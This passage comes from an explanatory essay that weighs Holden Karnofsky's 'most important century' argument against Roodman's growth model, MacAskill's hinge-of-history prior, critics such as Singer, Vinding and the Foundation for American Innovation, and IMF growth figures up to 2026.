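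He did not think gradual stagnation was the most likely outcome, because the long chart shows growth speeding up. The curve therefore matters to his conclusion here. He compared the world to a plane accelerating down a runway with little room left. But growth had not sped up for about sixty years. Someone who gives those decades more weight than the preceding millennia could accept the atom limit and still expect growth to slow gradually.

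Karnofsky thought science showed the same pattern as the economy. In Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which starts in 4 million BC, 553 of the 654 pages cover the years after 1500. He admitted that such books may favour recent events. Page counts show that discoveries have clustered in recent centuries, but not whether the pace is now rising or falling.

### The demand for extra proof

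Karnofsky made more modest use of Roodman's curve in *Forecasting transformative AI*, an essay of 17 August 2021. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He was mainly thinking of systems, which he called PASTA, that could automate nearly all the human work behind scientific and technological progress.

Karnofsky tried to explain why many people's first reaction to a forecast of such AI this century is to want very good evidence. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and PASTA might mean growth of 100% a year or more. On this view, the world does not usually change that fast, and if AI were about to transform everything, it ought to be raising growth already.

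His main reply was that growth rates have changed enormously over 12,000 years, so a forecast of another change doesn't need exceptional evidence just to be considered. A break can reasonably seem very unlikely to someone who looks only at the period since 1950, when steady growth has had no lasting break.

This is a good reason not to demand exceptional proof, but ordinary proof is still necessary. The record shows that large changes in growth are possible, but other evidence is needed to show that one is coming soon.

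Karnofsky gave the model's range for explosive growth as 2043 to 2065, without Davidson's adjustments for actual growth, which give later dates. But he called it a perspective on the burden of proof more than a "mainline forecast", and he quoted Roodman's warning to read the projection loosely, as "merely adding plausibility to an upswing in the next century".

The objection that AI should already be raising growth still has some force despite the long record of economic growth. Karnofsky acknowledged that steady growth made him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. In his Cold Takes note on economic history, he added that if automation outpaces its historical rate, growth models typically show output accelerating before machines can do everything. The lack of acceleration is therefore evidence against an imminent growth explosion, but much weaker evidence against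 one several decades away.

### From a special era to a special century

Karnofsky opened *This Can't Go On* by promising to start making the case for "a remarkable century, not just a remarkable era". The atom limit cannot establish that this century is remarkable within the era, because growth could continue at 2% until 2100 and for another 8,000 years without reaching the limit. People in the year 5000 could repeat the calculation and conclude, just as correctly, that their own century was among the fastest-growing of all time.

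Suppose, as Karnofsky did, that humanity will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation at some time in the next 100,000 years. That period contains 1,000 centuries, so without other evidence, the chance that the launch falls in any particular century is about 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky put the chance that the present century is the "most important century" at 15–30%, depending on which of his two definitions is used. He acknowledged that the starting figure was roughly a hundred times too low to support his estimate and that he still had a burden of proof to meet.

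Roodman's curve would close most of the gap if it were reliable, because it puts the explosion before 2100. But that date depends on growth returning to a path it had already fallen well below. Hanson's growth modes could also place dramatic change in this century, but only by assuming that two past transitions in the economy set the pattern for the next. Karnofsky relied most on the remaining argument, which is about AI. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he divided the series into three claims. The first was that a galaxy-wide civilisation is possible eventually. The second was that copying or automating human work could shorten the wait from 100,000 years to ten years or even one. The third, and the only one with a date, was that AI could make this happen this century.

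Karnofsky based that date on other evidence. In *AI Timelines*, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He drew on a survey of AI researchers whose answers implied about 70% by 2100, although differently worded questions had produced much later dates. He also used an estimate of when it would become affordable to train an AI model as big as a human brain, which gave about 80% by 2100. A more cautious method, based only on how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much effort they had put in, gave 20%.

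Karnofsky started from a two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century and added two further estimates. He thought there was at least a 50% chance that transformative AI would soon lead to a world in which humans were no longer the main force in events. If that happened, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 33% after the first estimate and 17% after the second, close to the range he claimed. None of the three probabilities comes directly from Roodman's model. The last two are Karnofsky's own judgements, so even a firm date for transformative AI would leave much of his claim about this century unproved.

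Most of what Karnofsky said about the era still holds without Roodman's curve. He didn't use the curve in his argument about the galaxy. His argument that the number of atoms limits growth requires only a growth rate and a count of atoms. Fast growth is recent whether it arrived gradually or in a jump. Economic theory can still support his claim that copying minds would speed up growth, although the claim loses some historical support without the curve.

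If Roodman's curve fails, Karnofsky can no longer claim that a growth explosion would "arguably be right on trend," because there is no such trend without the curve. He also loses a second line of evidence for his dates, since he had remarked that the model's range of 2043 to 2065 was not far from his own estimates for AI. The forecasts of AI would then have to support his dates without the curve. In an email published in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he still listed simple extrapolation of economic growth among the reasons to expect a transformation this century, along with surveys and estimates of computing costs.

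## Objections to the special-century claim and the evidence since 2021

### Value without matter

Some readers of *This Can't Go On* objected that the number of atoms need not limit economic growth, because with enough creativity people might keep making life better with the same atoms. Recent history gives this objection some support. The philosopher William MacAskill noted in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that the American economy had grown by about half in twenty years without using more energy.

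In a follow-up essay, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky granted that the objection is right in principle. If someone discovered an experience or a drug that people valued at $10^85, one purchase would be worth about 10^71 times annual world output, which is a little under $10^14. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so a single buyer, whose body contains only 10^28 of them, would push the economy past one of today's world economies per atom in the galaxy.

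He then asked what it would mean to value an experience that highly. Someone who values their own life at about a year of world output, and cares only about average outcomes, would accept near-certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having the experience. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took this gamble, there would be a roughly 90% chance that all of them lost.

Karnofsky also tried to give the other side every advantage:

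1. Suppose that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the whole world now produces in a year.
2. A "perfect year", in which every second is that good, is then worth about 3 × 10^8 times annual world output.
3. Suppose that every atom in the galaxy could be a person having a perfect year. The total is about 3 × 10^78 times today's output.
4. Growth of 2% a year reaches that total in 9,150 years.
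5. After another 1,200 years the economy is 20 billion times larger again, so each atom's year has to be 20 billion times better than perfect.

A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the figure in step 2 is ten times too high. Correcting it brings the date in step 4 forward by only about 115 years.

Karnofsky thought an economy like this would require beings who had worked out what they value and how to arrange matter to produce it. Once they knew that, he expected them to approach the limits quickly rather than grow at 2% a year for thousands of years. He offered this as a judgement of plausibility, not a mathematical proof. He also saw no reason why a trend only a couple of centuries old should last another 10,000 years.

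The essay depends on Karnofsky's stated assumption that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever is valuable about the world's output. Official statistics measure something narrower. Statisticians value new and improved goods at prices from around the time they appear, so measured output might keep rising even if nobody would ever make the trades in his example. Karnofsky left that possibility for another debate, but growth of that kind would be a poor measure of how much the world was changing, which is the subject of his series.

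A few months earlier, Anders Sandberg and David Manheim had approached the problem through physics in *What is the upper limit of value?* (2021). They looked at the next 100,000 years, during which the speed of light confines humanity to the Milky Way. Growth of 2% a year over that period would multiply output by 10^860. To see what the galaxy could supply, they imagined turning all its mass into people at once, about 4 × 10^40 of them, with no allowance for food or air. They added up everything these people would produce and expressed the total as an annual return on all that humanity could invest today.

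| Yearly production per person | Annual return over 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.08% |
| All of today's gross world product | 0.1% |
| $10^100 | 0.3% |

Over longer periods, the matter within reach grows at most with the cube of time, because it fills an expanding sphere. After t years, cubic growth has an annual rate of 3 ÷ t, which is 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000. If each kilogram can support only a limited amount of value, total value can't keep growing at a constant percentage rate indefinitely.

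Sandberg and Manheim argued that there must be some such limit, because the beings who value things are physical, and a finite region can store only a finite amount of information. But that limit is extremely loose. The largest number the galaxy could store would have about 3 × 10^133 digits, while 10^860 has only 861, so the limit on information alone would permit 2% growth for far longer than 100,000 years. The tighter limits depend, as Karnofsky's does, on a judgement about how much value a person could plausibly produce or enjoy.

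They concluded that exponential growth must eventually give way to something slower, so history must contain a turning point of some kind. They added that the turning point need not come soon, and that people might still be able to change course afterwards.

### The odds against any particular century

In 2011 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most decisive period if it acted wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill tested a narrower claim, that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He defined influence as how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now. The claim bears on whether philanthropists who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it. Money invested at 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, which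 is a reason to save unless today's opportunities are exceptional.

MacAskill's main argument starts from a prior, the probability to assign a claim before looking at the evidence. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million, meaning it is about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. By his account, a factor of 100 counts as decisive, and a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance gives about 3. The case that people today are so influential consists of informal arguments about future events, and he did not see how they could provide a factor of 10 million.

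People are sometimes right to believe very improbable things. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet anyone who sees the cards dealt can be confident of their order. But if the cards come out in perfect sequence, the more likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thought that people who conclude they live at the hinge of history should similarly suspect an error in their reasoning, since events in one's own time tend to seem more important than they are. He quoted Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to conquer the feudal lords because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages".

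MacAskill added an argument from the past. A well-educated European in 1600 might have believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. They would have done more good by passing money on to the present than by spending it. If knowledge and moral understanding keep improving, people in later centuries will be better placed than people today. Mogensen (2022) criticised both arguments in *The hinge of history hypothesis* and objected that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous in important ways.

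Karnofsky wrote that an argument close to MacAskill's had been his biggest source of hesitation. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, the prior for any given century is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a future of billions of years lowers it to less than 1 in 10 million. He settled on 1 in 1,000. Moving from there to his estimate of 15–30% takes a Bayes factor of roughly 180 to 430, which is a demanding standard but tens of thousands of times lower than MacAskill's.

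The two starting points are close. MacAskill considered today's rapid growth the strongest argument against his own position because, like Karnofsky, he thought such growth cannot last and the period must therefore be unusual. In his example, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in the present 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is 1 in 1,000 for each, which is Karnofsky's figure. But MacAskill thought the growth argument gave no reason to favour this century over the next few dozen. The remaining dispute is whether the evidence about AI is strong enough to single out this century.

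Karnofsky's reply that every view of the future is strange does not settle this, because it is about our era rather than this particular century. Anyone can check that humans still live on one planet, but the claim that this century is the decisive one depends on a long chain of reasoning, where MacAskill expects mistakes. An AI revolution could be larger than the industrial one and still not make this the most important century, if a later upheaval mattered more.

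Karnofsky also replied that some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusted any habit of reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. But the same habit would give people in every other century the right answer. His reply shows that strong evidence should be able to overcome the prior, which MacAskill already allows in his example of the cards.

MacAskill and Karnofsky were also making different claims. MacAskill gave the example of a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future but had no means of knowing it. That person lived at a pivotal time but was not influential in MacAskill's sense. Karnofsky's probabilities concern what will happen, such as whether humans stop being the main force in events. He could be right about the century even if the people living in it can do little to steer it.

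MacAskill has since written about a possible acceleration himself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses "a century in a decade" of progress and lists AI takeover and value lock-in among the challenges it could bring.

### What the belief could justify

The philosopher Peter Singer was more concerned with how people might act on the claim than with the odds. In a Project Syndicate essay that Common Dreams (2021) republished that October, he wrote that Karnofsky had led him to reconsider his view that humanity's place in the universe is not particularly significant. He accepted that people today might be making choices that affect billions of stars for billions of years.

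Singer worried, following the writer Phil Torres, that such stakes can make every problem short of extinction look tiny and can justify almost anything that improves the odds of survival. Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history to justify their crimes, and the Nazis used the promise of a thousand-year Reich in the same way. Singer did not suggest that anyone now writing about the hinge of history would support atrocities, but he pointed out that Marx had never imagined a regime of terror in his name either.

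Singer recommended reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people alive now and in the near future. This fits Karnofsky's estimate of 15–30%, which makes his claim more likely false than true, because helping people now is valuable whether or not the claim is true. Singer went further and said that enabling people to escape poverty and get an education was as likely as almost anything else to move a decisive period in the right direction. He gave no argument for this, and someone who thinks the main danger comes from a particular technology would probably rather work on that technology directly.

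### The case for slowing growth

The writer Magnus Vinding, who accepts physical limits much like Karnofsky's, thought growth might already have peaked, around 1960 to 1980. His essay *The future of growth*, published on his website, quotes Hanson's version of the atom calculation. It also cites a physicist's estimate that computing power could keep doubling every two years for at most 250 years before reaching its theoretical limit. Growth must therefore fall close to zero soon by cosmic standards, but the limits do not show whether it will speed up first.

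Vinding's evidence is that world output had doubled three times since 1965, while annual growth had fallen from about 6% to about 3%. Earlier in history, three doublings had brought faster growth, apart from rare fluctuations. With Roodman's scale effect of 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate. But the comparison starts near the fastest growth ever recorded, which makes the decline look steeper. Vinding claimed only a "non-trivial" chance that growth had already peaked.

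Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, added that most long-range forecasts by economists show growth declining, and that many technologies have little room left to improve. Electric motors, for example, already turn about 90% of the energy they use into motion. He also objected to Roodman's model because growth since 1980 falls in the low percentiles of its predictions, and those percentiles have generally dropped over time. He further argued that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs seemed to have stopped growing after 2018, but AI companies have since expanded it enormously.

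Vinding nevertheless called the present "an extremely special time", because later generations would look back on it, give or take a couple of centuries, as the period of fastest growth. A person can therefore accept much of Karnofsky's case for an unusual era without expecting explosive growth.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) is an essay aimed at economic models like Davidson's. If machines can do all the work, output depends mainly on the stock of capital, which now includes AI workers:

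output = A × K^α

Here K is capital, A is the level of technology and α measures how much extra capital adds to output. Growth fades if α is below 1, stays steady at exactly 1 and explodes above it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose 2023 paper the essay criticises, had pointed out that extra output also pays for research, which raises A. Using an estimate of 0.32 for the return on research, they found that growth could explode with α as low as 0.68.

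The essay's main objection is that the 0.32 would not stay fixed. American research productivity already halves about every 13 years, and returns might fall towards zero as the number of AI researchers grows. It also argues that gains in one industry do not add up across the economy. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits in making pizza more efficiently, but eventually people want hamburgers, and some ideas about pizza do not help make hamburgers. Consumption is also limited, because even the richest person has only 24 hours in a day.

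The Foundation for American Innovation essay predicts that AI will bring a possibly "quite dramatic" speed-up followed by a return to slower growth, but not growth of 30% a year for a sustained period. This conflicts less with Karnofsky's view than with forecasts of long-lasting explosive growth, because the explosion he describes also ends when technology nears its limits. A short burst might be enough for his argument. The argument about consumption is also weaker in his scenario, where digital people could be consumers as well as workers. The doubt about research returns is harder to answer, because the existing estimates are based on research done by humans.

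### Forecasts against the record

Von Foerster's predicted date for infinite population, 13 November 2026, has passed. In his 2020 post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman wrote that the prediction was "not looking more possible" as the date approached, since population growth had halved from its peak of 2.1% a year. He thought this should humble anyone forecasting the human future.

His own curve is still two decades from its end date, but the growth rates it implies are already open to comparison. A simplified calculation, which Roodman did not make and which leaves out random shocks and depreciation, gives

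growth after t years = g ÷ (1 − B × g × t)

where g is the starting rate. With B at 0.55 and growth of 7% in 2020, the rate for 2026 is 0.07 ÷ (1 − 0.55 × 0.07 × 6), or about 9%.

Actual world growth has been about a third of that. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) gave an estimate of 3.3% for 2024. A year later, the IMF put growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The table also includes the lower starting rates that Davidson used.

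| Growth rate in 2020 | Rate for 2026 (simplified calculation) | IMF forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, the model's own median | 9.1% | 3.1%, world |
| 3.5%, recent world average | 4.0% | 3.1%, world |
| 2%, frontier economies | 2.1% | 2.1%, advanced economies |

War in the Middle East and high oil prices explain some of the weak growth in 2026, but not the shortfall in 2025, when the unadjusted curve predicted growth of nearly 9%. Six years of slow growth do not formally refute such a noisy model, but they add to decades in which it predicted faster growth than occurred.

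The match in the last row is weak evidence for acceleration, since steady growth of 2% would fit just as well. On the accelerating path, the rate would be only about 2.6% in 2040. It will take many years of growth figures for the richest economies to distinguish slow acceleration from none.

### Whether AI is restoring the loop

World output is a late and noisy sign of whether AI is restoring the feedback loop between ideas and output. It helps to ask separately whether output is funding more AI systems and whether those systems are producing ideas that raise output.

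The IMF said in its October 2026 outlook that the AI boom was offsetting the damage from expensive oil and gas, ABC News reported. But spending on chips and data centres raises growth for a while whether or not the systems ever produce useful ideas. Hou (2026), summarising the same outlook for the Chinese outlet Yicai, wrote that the IMF regards AI investment so far as a boost to demand, and that it is not yet clear whether higher productivity will follow. The IMF expected the American economy, home to many of the leading AI companies, to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

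Heavy investment doesn't show that the loop is starting to form, because companies would also invest heavily if they merely expected it to. Even a loop that sped up AI research would fall far short of Roodman's equation, which describes an entire economy whose growth keeps speeding up as output rises. AI research is a small part of the world's work, and better AI models would still have to raise output in farming, construction, medicine and everything else. Toby Ord doubted even the narrower loop in a 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He thought AI self-improvement was dangerous but "might not even work", and that transformative AI was probably a decade away.

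Karnofsky now works at the AI company Anthropic, so he has a professional stake in the technology he once assessed while working at a foundation. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he called the arrival of advanced AI "maybe humanity's most important event ever" while urging people with all kinds of skills to help make it go well. He said AI safety now had plenty of practical projects for them.
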